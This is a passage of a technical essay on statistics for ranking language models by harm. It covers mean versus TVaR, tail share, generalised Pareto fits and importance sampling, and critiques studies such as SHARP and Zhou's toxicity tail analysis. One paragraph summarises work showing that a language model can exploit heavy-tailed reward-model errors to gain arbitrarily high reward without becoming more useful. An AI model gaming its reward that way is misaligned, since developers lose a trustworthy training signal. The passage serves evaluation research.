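But this argument applies to win rates and not to the mean, which does reflect margins. None of the paper's ranking tables includes a ranking by the mean alone. The appendix also defines the win rate in two ways, first as the share of prompts on which a model does at least as well as every rival, and then as the share of rivals with a lower average. With a single combined score, the second definition ranks models by their means. The paper doesn't specify which definition the tables use. If they use the second, Flan-T5 is a good example of a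 tail changing a ranking by mean, but if they use the first, the result has no bearing on the mean.

Either way, averaging over the tail contributes little. The twelve models form 66 pairs, and the published ranks can be compared pair by pair:

| Pairs ordered differently, out of 66 | First-order ranking | Second-order ranking | Second-order ranking of ChatGPT's verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 11 | 13 | 16 |
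| First-order ranking | – | 4 | 9 |
| Second-order ranking | 4 | – | 9 |

The last column uses ChatGPT's verdicts from comparing the models' answers two at a time. Nitsure and colleagues treat these verdicts as a stand-in for human judgement. The two dominance rankings agree with ChatGPT equally well, and both agree with it better than the win rate does. Most of the improvement therefore comes from dropping the win rate, and TVaR adds nothing measurable.

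The paper's case is stronger against another common statistic, the mean combined with the standard deviation. Suppose one model always scores 0.5 for harm, and another scores 0.5 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise. The second model is never worse, but its mean plus its standard deviation is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60, against 0.50 for the first, because unusually good outputs also raise the standard deviation. A model whose scores are never higher than another's can't have a higher TVaR. In the toxicity data described next, using the standard deviation instead of TVaR swapped the top two models on one measure of attacks on identity groups.

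### Five models and toxic text

The second experiment does concern harm. Nitsure and colleagues took about 10,000 toxic and 10,000 non-toxic prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, sampled ten completions of each from five open models, and scored them with six Perspective attributes, including insults and threats. They scored each completion twice, once alone and once together with its prompt. These are the second-order ranks on the combined score, where 1 is the least toxic:

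| Prompts | Text scored | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | MPT 30B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | completion | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Toxic | prompt and completion | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Non-toxic | completion | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Non-toxic | prompt and completion | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Both | completion | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both | prompt and completion | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

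The first-order ranks differ from these only in the first row, where Llama 2 7B and 13B swap places. Changing which text is scored has a larger effect, moving Llama 2 70B from fourth to first on the toxic prompts. An evaluator who wants a reliable ranking would do better to focus on which text to score than on which order of dominance to use.

The last row is hard to explain. Falcon came last on both the toxic and the non-toxic prompts, but second on the two sets combined. If one model exactly dominates another on each half of a test, it also dominates the other model on the whole test. The relaxed measure doesn't guarantee this, and combining the sets also changes the percentiles. Still, such a large jump is a reason not to rely heavily on these ranks.

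### Eleven models ranked by mean and by TVaR

In SHARP (January 2026), Abhishek and colleagues report both the average and TVaR for every model, so the two rankings can be compared directly. Eleven models each answered the same 901 socially sensitive prompts once. Three judge models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rated each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information, without being told which model wrote it.

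For each of the four kinds of harm, a formula combines the three judges' scores $x_1, x_2, x_3$ into one that lies between their average and their maximum:

$$0.2\,\ln\left(\frac{e^{x_1/0.2}+e^{x_2/0.2}+e^{x_3/0.2}}{3}\right)$$

If two judges give 0.1 and the third gives 0.7, the result is 0.50, compared with an average of 0.30. A high score from one judge therefore has a lot of influence, which suits a study of rare harms but also produces more false alarms.

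The four sub-scores $h_i$ then become one harm score, $H = 1-\prod_i(1-h_i)$, as if each were the probability of a separate failure. Four sub-scores of 0.3 give 0.76. The main results use log-risk, the logarithmic version of $H$. At $\alpha = 0.95$, the tail holds about 45 prompts per model. The table gives 95% bootstrap intervals in brackets, and the last column applies the earlier formula for the tail share, 0.05 × TVaR / mean:

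| Model | Mean log-risk | TVaR at 0.95 | Tail share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 (0.13 to 0.19) | 1.69 (1.31 to 2.00) | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 (0.40 to 0.52) | 3.50 (3.15 to 3.83) | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 (0.39 to 0.52) | 3.78 (3.30 to 4.25) | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 (0.49 to 0.63) | 3.87 (3.48 to 4.27) | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.59 (0.51 to 0.67) | 3.90 (3.34 to 4.67) | 33% |
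| GPT-4o | 0.75 (0.67 to 0.83) | 4.52 (4.07 to 4.94) | 30% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.21 (1.11 to 1.31) | 5.29 (4.95 to 5.61) | 22% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.30 (1.19 to 1.41) | 5.73 (5.11 to 6.49) | 22% |
| Mistral Large | 1.32 (1.20 to 1.45) | 5.99 (5.28 to 6.88) | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.97 (1.82 to 2.12) | 7.93 (6.65 to 9.33) | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 (2.00 to 2.31) | 8.40 (6.89 to 10.17) | 19% |

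Ranking the models by TVaR instead of the average swaps only two neighbours, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other 54 of the 55 pairs stay in the same order.

Even this swap is probably noise. The two TVaRs differ by 0.28, and their intervals imply standard errors of about 0.17 and 0.24. The difference would be significant only if the errors of the two estimates had a correlation of at least about 0.8. The actual correlation is probably much lower, because the models' scores on the same prompt are only weakly correlated.

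Other choices affect the ranking as much or more. Moving the tail level from 0.95 to either 0.90 or 0.975 also reverses one pair, judging by the rank correlations in the paper. Removing Claude or Gemini from the panel of judges reverses three pairs.

### Do the paper's claims hold up?

SHARP's abstract claims that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in tail exposure and volatility. The table doesn't support this for TVaR. Among pairs of models whose means are within 10% of each other, the largest difference in TVaR is 13%, between gpt-oss-120b and Mistral Large. When one model's TVaR is at least twice another's, its mean is at least 2.8 times the other's.

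Abhishek and colleagues also present gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat as an example of a "decision flip", in which two models have nearly the same mean but TVaR puts them in a different order. However, these two models rank seventh and eighth by both mean and TVaR. The interval for the difference between their TVaRs runs from −0.23 to 1.25, so the data don't establish which one has the worse tail.

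The claim that TVaR separates the models much more than the mean does is true only of absolute differences, which are larger because TVaR values are larger. Relative differences are smaller under TVaR. Llama 3.1 405B's mean is 13.7 times Claude Sonnet 4.5's, but its TVaR is only 5.0 times as high. The paired bootstrap distinguished 44 of the 55 model pairs (80%) by TVaR, while a rank-based test of the same models on all 901 prompts distinguished 48.

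The paper makes more cautious claims about models that rank close together, and recommends sorting models into tiers instead of ranking them strictly. This is sensible, although the tiers have no clear boundaries. Qwen3-235B's interval overlaps with those of both Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which don't overlap with each other.

The mean and TVaR can rank two models differently because the mean is a weighted average of TVaR and the average of all the other outputs. At $\alpha = 0.95$, a model with a worse tail still has the better mean if its other outputs are better by more than 1/19 of the difference in TVaR. To have a better mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro despite its worse tail, Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed an advantage of 0.015 on the other outputs, and it had one of 0.030. This threshold is so low that one would expect several reversals among 55 pairs if tails varied independently of the rest of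 the outputs. In this study, however, the models with the worst tails nearly always gave worse answers to ordinary prompts too.

### Where the two statistics do disagree

In SHARP, TVaR ranks the kinds of harm differently from the mean, although it ranks the models the same. Unreliable information has the highest mean of the four kinds of harm for all eleven models, but bias has a higher TVaR than unreliable information for nine of them. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, the means are 0.10 for bias and 0.12 for unreliable information, but the TVaRs are 0.74 and 0.66. Unreliable answers seem to be common and moderately harmful, and biased ones rarer but more serious, so a developer who looked only at means might work on the wrong problem first.

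But part of this reversal may come from the formulas. The bias formula combines the severity of the bias with the number of groups it affects, then multiplies the result by up to 1.5 if the bias is explicit or concerns several identities at once. The formula for unreliable information has no such multiplier, so the worst biased answers get a boost that the worst unreliable ones do not.

The tail share also shows a difference between models that neither ranking shows. About 45 prompts account for more than half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured log-risk, and one person could read all of those answers in an afternoon and look for a common cause. For Llama 3.1 405B, the worst 45 prompts account for only 19%. Fixing all of them would still leave four fifths of the total, so that model needs better general training more than it needs fixes for specific prompts.

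These shares depend on the scale, as does any statistic that averages scores. On the original scale from 0 to 1, they are about 38% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8% for Llama 3.1 405B. The shares still differ greatly, but neither is more than half. Llama's share could hardly be higher on that scale, because its mean is 0.61 and no output can score above 1.

### How far do these results reach?

Abhishek and colleagues list several limits. They had no human ratings to check the judges against, and two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the models being tested. The prompts are mostly in English and reflect Western concerns, and each conversation has only one turn.

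Each model also answered each prompt only once, so the study can't detect a model that usually answers a prompt safely but occasionally gives a terrible answer. Angell and colleagues criticise current safety evaluations for disregarding such rare answers. The mean and TVaR also seem most likely to differ when these answers are included, since two models with the same typical answer could have very different rare ones. The agreement between the two rankings is therefore good evidence about tails over prompts but almost none about tails over repeated outputs.

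Work from later in 2026 covers newer models but uses statistics other than TVaR. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) graded the severity of factual errors, rather than harm, from 0 to 4 for 21 open-weight models. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both made errors on 58.6% of questions. But according to the fitted slopes, each extra point of severity made errors about 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek and 13 times rarer for Ministral. If the slopes are right, DeepSeek's errors are more often serious, a difference that error rates don't measure.

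The mean severity might show it, though, and Wang compares the slope only with the error rate. The evidence is also weak. The main result, based on human scores, is that 85 of 210 pairs of models have similar error rates but clearly different slopes. But the raters scored only 519 answers from 15 models, which form only 105 pairs. With judge models as scorers, the count is 31. When Wang merged the nine severity grades into five, the new ranking of models had a correlation of only 0.16 with the original. Zhou found that, for four open-weight models, the shape of the tail added no information beyond the bulk of the toxicity scores.

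Eshra and colleagues tested more recent systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and suggest comparing candidate models by tail risk. They measure the probability of an extremely long or repetitive response, which is an exceedance probability, not a TVaR. Their estimates vary considerably with the model they use to generate the prompts.

The mean and TVaR have not yet been compared for agents, which take actions as well as write text. Abhishek and colleagues name this comparison as future work. Each harm score would have to cover a whole task instead of a single response. TVaR could be easier to justify for agents, because some harms from actions, such as money spent or files lost, are measured in units that can be added together.

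### When TVaR adds something to the mean

The definition of the tail share gives a precise answer. For any two models with positive means,

$$\frac{\mathrm{TVaR}_\alpha(A)}{\mathrm{TVaR}_\alpha(B)} = \frac{\text{mean}(A)}{\text{mean}(B)} \times \frac{\text{tail share}(A)}{\text{tail share}(B)}$$

If two models have the same tail share, the ratio of their TVaRs equals the ratio of their means, so TVaR adds nothing to the comparison. This happens when nearly all of each model's harm lies in the tail, as when harmful outputs are rare and the other outputs are harmless, and also when each model's harm is spread evenly. TVaR reverses the ranking only if the model with the lower mean has the higher tail share and the tail shares differ by a larger factor than the means.

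In SHARP, the tail share falls fairly steadily as the mean rises. It falls by a factor of 2.75 from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Llama 3.1 405B, so their TVaRs are closer together than their means, but the order stays the same.

Two kinds of comparison are more likely to break this pattern. The first is between versions of the same model before and after a change aimed only at severe harms. If a developer halved the log-risk of Llama 3.1 405B's worst 45 answers, the mean would fall by only about 10%. TVaR would fall much further, though by less than half, because other answers would move into the tail. The second is between a model with a filter and one without, since a filter that blocks only flagrant outputs lets ordinary rudeness through. No published study seems to have tested either case with enough outputs, but both are better reasons to calculate TVaR than ranking models on a leaderboard.

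TVaR can also be used to screen models, and Abhishek and colleagues propose accepting only those whose TVaR is below a chosen tolerance. For their eleven models, almost any such limit accepts the same models as some limit on the mean would. The exception is a TVaR limit between 3.50 and 3.78, which accepts Gemini 1.5 Pro and rejects Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This agreement may not last once developers optimise for a limit, because a limit on the mean lets them offset a few terrible outputs with many slightly better ones.

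Developers who already publish a violation rate, the share of outputs that break a safety rule, need only one more number to get most of the way to TVaR. If fewer than 5% of outputs are violations and they are the highest-scoring ones, their contribution to TVaR at 0.95 is

$$\frac{\text{violation rate} \times \text{average severity of a violation}}{0.05}$$

At a violation rate of 1%, an average severity of 0.4 contributes 0.08 to TVaR and an average severity of 0.9 contributes 0.18, but two models with these severities would tie on violation rate alone. OpenAI's simulated deployments, for example, estimate how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. Grading the severity of the cases they find would take little extra work, since a person or an automated grader has to read those outputs anyway. Ideally, a developer would publish the mean, TVaR and violation rate together, since all three come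 from the same scores, along with the tail level, the tail count and an interval for each estimate.

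## Can a fitted curve replace tail outputs that were not sampled?

With 2,000 outputs, the tail at $\alpha = 0.999$ holds two scores, and at 0.9999 the plug-in estimate of TVaR is the highest score. Evaluators can instead use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare and unusually large values. They fit a curve to a larger group of high scores, such as the top 100, and calculate the rest of the tail from the curve. This method is common in hydrology and insurance, but the evidence that it works for harm scores is weak so far. The most careful test on language models mainly showed ways the method can give wrong answers.

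### From high scores to a curve

The usual method has the name "peaks over threshold". The evaluator picks a high threshold $u$, such as the 95th percentile, and keeps only the exceedances, the amounts by which scores lie above it. A theorem from the 1970s explains why one type of curve should fit them. For nearly every distribution in common use, the exceedances come closer and closer to a generalised Pareto distribution as the threshold rises:

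$$\Pr(S-u > y \mid S>u) = \left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale $\sigma$ sets the typical size of an exceedance, and the tail index $\xi$ sets how slowly the tail thins out. At $\xi = 0$ the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$, an exponential tail, in which the share of outputs above a score falls to 37% of its value each time the score rises by $\sigma$. A positive $\xi$ gives a heavier tail, and a negative $\xi$ gives a tail that ends at a maximum score of $u-\sigma/\xi$. Software finds the values of $\xi$ and $\sigma$ that make the observed exceedances most probable.

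If a share $\phi$ of all outputs lies above $u$, the curve gives quantiles at any stricter level:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha = u + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{\phi}{1-\alpha}\right)^{\xi}-1\right]$$

TVaR follows from two properties of the curve. Above any higher threshold $v$, the exceedances again follow a generalised Pareto distribution, with the same $\xi$ and a scale of $\sigma+\xi(v-u)$. The average exceedance is the scale divided by $1-\xi$. Using VaR as the new threshold and adding the average exceedance gives

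$$\mathrm{TVaR}_\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha+\sigma-\xi u}{1-\xi}, \qquad \xi<1$$

The smooth distribution from the comparison of confidence bounds, $F(s) = 1-(1-s)^9$, happens to have exactly this shape, so it makes a convenient example. Suppose an evaluator has 2,000 outputs and sets $u$ at the 95th percentile, 0.283. The 100 exceedances give the correct values, $\xi = -0.111$ and $\sigma = 0.0797$. At $\alpha = 0.999$, $\phi/(1-\alpha)$ is 0.05/0.001 = 50, so VaR is

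$$0.283 + \frac{0.0797}{-0.111}\left(50^{-0.111}-1\right) = 0.536$$

and TVaR is (0.536 + 0.0797 + 0.111 × 0.283)/1.111 = 0.582, which is the true value.

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate $\xi$ and $\sigma$, and the resulting errors grow with distance from the threshold. By the usual large-sample formulas, the fitted TVaR has a standard error of about 0.04. The average of the top two scores has about the same standard error, so here the fit gains almost nothing from using fifty times as many outputs. The fit does better at $\alpha = 0.9999$, where the true TVaR is 0.68 and the highest of 2,000 scores averages only 0.59. The fitted value would average close to 0.68, though with a standard error of 0.08.

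The fitted upper limit is even less certain. The standard error of $\xi$ is 0.09 in this example. Lowering the estimate by one standard error moves the limit to about 0.72, and raising it by the same amount moves the limit to about 3.5, on a scale that ends at 1.

Fitting helps more when tails are heavy. Troop, Godin and Yu (2021), in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR*, simulated samples of 5,000 to 50,000 from fifteen heavy-tailed distributions and estimated TVaR at 0.998. Their corrected version of the fit almost always had a smaller total error than the plug-in average. However, all fifteen distributions had a positive $\xi$ and no upper limit, so the result doesn't apply to scores between 0 and 1. Even with these heavy tails, their 95% confidence interval contained the true TVaR only 73% of the time for the worst of the fifteen.

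### When the fitted TVaR is infinite

The formula for TVaR requires $\xi$ below 1, because at 1 or above the average is infinite. At $\xi = 1$, the one-in-1,000 score is roughly ten times the one-in-100 score, and the one-in-10,000 score is ten times higher still. Each band of outputs is ten times rarer than the last but scores ten times as high, so each adds about the same amount to the average. The curve has no upper limit, so there are infinitely many bands and their sum is infinite. At $\xi = 0.5$, scores rise only about threefold per band, so each band adds about a third as much as the last and the sum is finite.

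A sample from such a distribution still gives a finite plug-in TVaR, but the estimate tends to keep rising as the sample grows. Some financial losses may follow such a distribution, but a harm score with a maximum of 1 can't, because its TVaR is an average of scores and can't exceed 1. A curve with any $\xi$ of zero or more has no upper limit, so it can describe part of a bounded score's tail but never all of it.

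### Does the tail index add anything to TVaR?

Two models with the same mean and TVaR could have different tail indices, and the one with the higher index would have more extreme scores at very strict levels. Interest in this possibility came partly from work on reward models, which score text so that developers can train a language model to produce higher-scoring text. Training usually includes a penalty for moving far from the original model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a language model can get an arbitrarily high reward for almost no penalty while becoming no more useful. They also examined two open reward models, using up to 30,000 sampled texts at a time, and found rewards mostly consistent with light tails.

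Zhou tested whether $\xi$ separates models that the mean and TVaR do not. Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo each completed 30,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, and Detoxify scored the completions. Zhou fixed five checks before the full runs. To be worth comparing, a pair of models had to meet all of them:

1. The means are practically equal, by an equivalence test.
2. The TVaRs at 0.9 are practically equal, by the same kind of test.
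3. Each model has at least 500 exceedances.
4. A goodness-of-fit test (Anderson–Darling) does not reject the fitted curve for either model.
5. Moving the threshold by two percentiles in either direction changes each $\xi$ by less than 0.05.

A pair that met these conditions counted as different if the 95% intervals for $\xi$ did not overlap and the estimates were more than 0.10 apart. No pair passed in the end, but three apparent findings arose during the analysis, each for a different reason.

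### A gap that vanished with more data

Zhou's pilot run tested Qwen2.5-3B with and without added noise, but each set of 2,000 prompts left only 100 scores above the 95th percentile. The estimate of $\xi$ rose from 0.69 with no noise to 0.97 with 25% noise. This gap of 0.28 was nearly three times the smallest gap that would count as a finding, and the fitted curves easily passed the goodness-of-fit test. But with 30,000 prompts, the two estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a gap of 0.009.

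The gap between the two pilot estimates of the tail index was weak evidence of a real difference. The standard error of each estimate is approximately $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{n_u}$, where $n_u$ is the number of exceedances. The standard error of the difference is therefore about 0.26, so the gap was barely one standard error. The two confidence intervals also overlapped heavily. The goodness-of-fit test did not guard against a misleading fit, because many different curves are compatible with 100 exceedances.

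The same formula shows how many exceedances each model needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap $\Delta\xi$ in a test at the 5% level:

$$n_u \ge \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,(1+\xi)^2}{(\Delta\xi)^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,(1+\xi)^2}{(\Delta\xi)^2}$$

For tails with $\xi$ near zero, Zhou gives these minimum sizes:

| True gap in ξ | Exceedances per model | Prompts per model, threshold at the 95th percentile |
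|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 |
| 0.07 | 3,204 | 64,080 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 |
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 |

These figures are optimistic. If $\xi$ is near 0.9, as it was in the larger run, the factor $(1+\xi)^2$ raises the requirement for a gap of 0.10 to about 5,700 exceedances, or 113,000 prompts. Zhou's rule of non-overlapping intervals is also stricter than the test behind the table. In simulations with known tail indices, the rule accepted a true gap of 0.15 in 90% of trials with 1,500 exceedances per model. For a true gap of 0.10, the acceptance rate levelled off at about 46% as the number of exceedances grew. It can't go much higher, because half of the estimated gaps fall below 0.10 when the true gap is exactly 0.10. The rule accepted at most 4% of pairs with no true gap.

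### Heavy tails that depended on the scale

On Detoxify's own scale from 0 to 1, all four models appeared to have extremely heavy tails. Zhou then converted the scores to log-odds, $\ln(s/(1-s))$, which have no upper limit, and fitted the curves again:

| Model | ξ, scores from 0 to 1, 95th percentile | Goodness-of-fit p | ξ, log-odds, 99th percentile | Goodness-of-fit p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.907 | 0.080 | −0.004 | 0.44 |
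| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.976 | 0.020 | −0.055 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.934 | 0.004 | −0.099 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.210 | 0.002 | −0.179 | 0.25 |

Mistral-Nemo's $\xi$ of 1.210 implies an infinite TVaR for a score that cannot exceed 1. The other three values are not much more plausible. At $\xi = 0.976$, the formula for TVaR multiplies the scale by 42. The goodness-of-fit test rejected three of the four curves at the 5% level, so an evaluator who ran it would have noticed a problem. When Zhou raised the threshold to the 99th percentile without changing the scale, Mistral-Nemo's estimate dropped to −1.01, which implies a very light tail instead of a very heavy one.

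Zhou attributes these estimates to the scores' upper limit of 1. Many different toxic completions get almost the same score just below it, and 14% of Mistral-Nemo's scores above the 99th percentile were over 0.9. Zhou's proof shows that this clustering drives the estimate towards −1. It doesn't explain the estimates near +1, but a simple example explains both.

Suppose the log-odds of a model's worst 5% of outputs have an exponential tail that starts at −3, a score of 0.047, with $\sigma = 1$. On the log-odds scale, $\xi = 0$. Exponentiating these values gives the odds, $s/(1-s)$, and turns equal steps into equal multiples, so the exponential tail becomes one with $\xi = 1$. A small score is almost equal to its odds, so a curve fitted to low scores also has $\xi$ near 1. Scores cannot exceed 1, and close to that limit they are spread almost evenly, as in a generalised Pareto distribution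 with $\xi = -1$.

| Scale | ξ just above the threshold | ξ near the top | TVaR at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Odds | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| Score from 0 to 1 | about 1 | −1 | 0.15 |

All three rows describe the same outputs, so the tail index, like TVaR, depends on the scoring scale as well as the model. The log-odds result supports only the claim that a generalised Pareto curve fits the scores better on that scale, though Zhou calls the result the true tail shape.

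An evaluator who fits the curve on log-odds can get a TVaR on the original scale by converting each quantile back and then averaging the results, which keeps the TVaR below 1. Converting the log-odds TVaR itself gives the wrong value. In the example, a log-odds TVaR of −2 converts to a score of 0.12, but the correct TVaR is 0.15.

### Where should the tail start?

On the log-odds scale, Zhou compared all six pairs of models at five thresholds, from the 95th to the 99th percentile. At the 97th, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B met the first four conditions, their tail-shape estimates were 0.139 apart, and their intervals did not overlap. But this was the most striking of thirty comparisons, and the pair failed the fifth condition. Qwen's estimate was 0.008 at the 97th percentile and −0.004 at the 99th, so the large change must have come at the 95th. An evaluator who had looked only at the 97th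 percentile could have published a difference in tail shape.

Choosing the threshold is hard even without any temptation to pick the best result. A threshold that is too low biases the fit by including ordinary scores that don't follow the curve, and one that is too high leaves too few exceedances. Nila, Das and Balakrishna (2026), in *A Flexible Modeling of Extremes in the Presence of Inliers*, describe two rules, taking everything above the 90th percentile or taking the $\sqrt{n}$ highest values. With 30,000 outputs, the first rule gives 3,000 exceedances and the second gives 173, so they could easily produce different tail indices.

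Statisticians often plot the estimated index against the threshold instead and look for a flat stretch. This depends on the reader's judgement, and the plots can mislead when many values are at or near zero. *Robust Modeling of Extremes in the Presence of Inliers* (Nila, Das and Balakrishna, 2026) shows this using simulated data with a known threshold. Harm scores often contain many such values because models refuse requests. In Larsen's study, Qwen3-8B refused so often that even the 90th percentile would be zero if refusals were scored as zero.

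Nila and colleagues propose a single model with separate parts for the zeros, the middle of the distribution and the tail. It estimates the threshold together with the other parameters, so it accounts for uncertainty in the threshold. But they designed it for data such as rainfall, and it has to describe the ordinary scores correctly as well as the extreme ones. For harm scores, it seems safer to report $\xi$ and the fitted TVaR over a range of thresholds that the evaluator chose in advance.

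### How strong is the negative result?

Zhou concludes that the tail index added nothing to the mean and TVaR for these models, prompts and scorer. This conclusion rests on one pair of models. Mistral-Nemo's mean and TVaR were 2.3 to 2.8 times those of the other models, and two of the remaining three pairs failed the equivalence test for TVaR. That left only Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, whose tail index estimates differed by 0.095, just under the required 0.10, and had overlapping intervals.

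Zhou planned to use the original scores with a threshold at the 95th percentile, but reported the final comparison on log-odds at the 99th, where the fitted curves passed the goodness-of-fit test for all four models. Zhou acknowledges making this choice after seeing the results, and notes that no pair passes every check at any of the five thresholds.

But the change of threshold causes a larger problem than the paper reports. The top 1% of 30,000 outputs is only 300 exceedances, below Zhou's minimum of 500. With 300, the true gap must be about 0.23 for the standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Zhou's stricter rule would accept a true gap of 0.10 about 6% of the time by the normal approximation, not the 46% that the paper gives from its simulations. As the pilot showed, having so few exceedances also makes the goodness-of-fit test less likely to reject a poor curve. The fifth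 check can't be done in full at the 99th percentile, because it would need a threshold two percentiles higher.

So the study gives little evidence about whether the two models' tail indices differ. It gives much stronger evidence that estimates of the tail index are unreliable even with 30,000 outputs per model, which is more than most evaluations have. The checks also need to be tested on real outputs whose tail shapes do differ, since so far they have only rejected differences.

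Zhou repeated the analysis with a different score, the average negative log-probability that another language model assigns to a completion's tokens. This score has no upper limit, so scores can't cluster at a maximum. The goodness-of-fit test still rejected the curve for every model at all three thresholds. The highest scores went to fragments of computer code, website boilerplate and odd formatting instructions, which have little in common with ordinary completions or with each other. A single smooth curve poorly describes a tail that mixes several kinds of output, and a tail of harmful outputs could easily be such a mixture.

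### Do later studies support fitted tails?

Wang's study of factual errors might seem to contradict Zhou, because it reports that the slope of the severity distribution separates many models with similar error rates. However, the slope is not a tail index. Wang fits an exponential curve, which fixes $\xi$ at zero, and calculates the slope $b$ from the average severity $\bar m$ above a cutoff $m_{\min}$:

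$$b = \frac{0.434}{\bar{m}-m_{\min}+0.25}$$

A low slope therefore just means a high average above the cutoff, which is close to what TVaR measures. If the differences are real, they are a reason to report an average of the worst errors alongside the error rate, but not to estimate $\xi$.

The cutoffs are a weakness in this study too, because a procedure picks a separate one for each model. On the judges' scores, it chose 0.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.5 for Ministral-14B, the pair that Wang uses as the main example, so DeepSeek's slope describes all of its errors while Ministral's describes only the worst 4%. With one cutoff for all models, the number of distinguishable pairs ranges from 22 to 38 for cutoffs between 1.5 and 2.5, then falls to 2 at a cutoff of 3.0. Larger models have heavier tails with the separate cutoffs (a rank correlation of −0.56 between size and slope) but lighter tails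 with a common cutoff of 1.5 (+0.84).

Wang also tried to extrapolate, which is the main purpose of a fitted tail. Wang used curves fitted to errors on easy questions to predict how many severe errors each model would make on hard ones. The predictions were too low for 17 of the 21 models and within a factor of 1.5 for the other four. This was a demanding test because hard questions made errors of every severity more common, and no curve fitted to easy questions could have predicted the size of that increase.

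Extrapolation can also fail when the prompts come from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, took real user prompts marked as toxic and scored each by the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. They fitted a line to the highest scores in a small set, which on their scale amounts to assuming $\xi = 0$, and used it to predict the highest score in a larger set. The prediction was too low for all eleven models. Angell and colleagues forecast the worst query reliably with a similar approach, but they split one collection of paraphrased questions at random, so both parts probably contained the same kinds of question.

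A generalised Pareto curve can correct some of these errors because it lets $\xi$ differ from zero. But as Schwarzer and Niekum point out, it cannot account for a rare kind of failure that is missing from the sample. Suppose a model's scores follow the smooth distribution from the worked example, except that one prompt in 5,000 triggers a response with a score of 1. The true TVaR at 0.9999 is 1, since such responses fill the whole tail. A sample of 2,000 outputs has a 67% chance of containing none of them. In that case, the fitted TVaR would be about 0.68, and goodness-of-fit tests would not reveal the error, because the curve describes the sampled outputs correctly.

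A fitted TVaR is a reasonable estimate only if the unsampled outputs are more extreme versions of the ones in the tail. An evaluator with a large sample can test part of this assumption by fitting the curve to 2,000 of 30,000 outputs and comparing its TVaR at 0.999 with the average of the 30 worst in the full set. This comparison isn't possible beyond the level the full set reaches, and a report should list a fitted figure separately from the plug-in estimate, with its threshold, scale and number of exceedances.

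## How can harms too rare for ordinary sampling be measured?

If a model gives a seriously harmful answer with probability 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 sampled answers contain one on average. But the chance that they contain none is

$$(1-0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37$$

An evaluator who finds no harmful output among 10,000 can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the probability of harm is below about 3 in 10,000. If harm has probability $p$, the observed rate in $n$ outputs has a relative standard error of about $1/\sqrt{np}$. Reducing that error to 10% requires about 100 harmful outputs, which means sampling about a million outputs if the probability is 1 in 10,000 and 100 million if it is 1 in a million.

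Using TVaR does not reduce the number of outputs needed to measure very rare harms. Such harms barely affect it at $\alpha = 0.95$, and at $\alpha = 0.9999$ only 100 of a million outputs fall in the tail. Fitting a curve substitutes an assumption about the tail's shape for the missing outputs. The alternative is to sample the rare outputs more often and then correct the estimate for the oversampling.

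### How importance sampling works

Importance sampling has four steps:

1. Choose a proposal, a second distribution of outputs in which harm is common. For a language model, this is usually a less safe version of the same model.
2. Sample $n$ outputs from the proposal and score them.
3. Calculate the probability of each output under the original model, $\pi(y)$, and under the proposal, $q(y)$. Both are products of token probabilities, which the software can read off. Their ratio is the output's weight.
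4. Average the weighted results.

With $h_i = 1$ for a harmful output and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i h_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

It is unbiased, because the proposal's probabilities cancel when we average over its outputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[w h] = \sum_y q(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}\,h(y) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,h(y) = p$$

This requires that the proposal can produce every harmful output that the original model can.

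For the model with a harm probability of 0.0001, an ideal proposal might give a harmful answer half the time, with every harmful answer 5,000 times as likely as before. Each harmful answer has a weight of 1/5,000, or 0.0002. A sample of 500 contains about 250 harmful answers, so the estimate is about 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, with a relative error of about 4.5%. Ordinary sampling would need about five million outputs for the same precision.

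### How the weights can mislead

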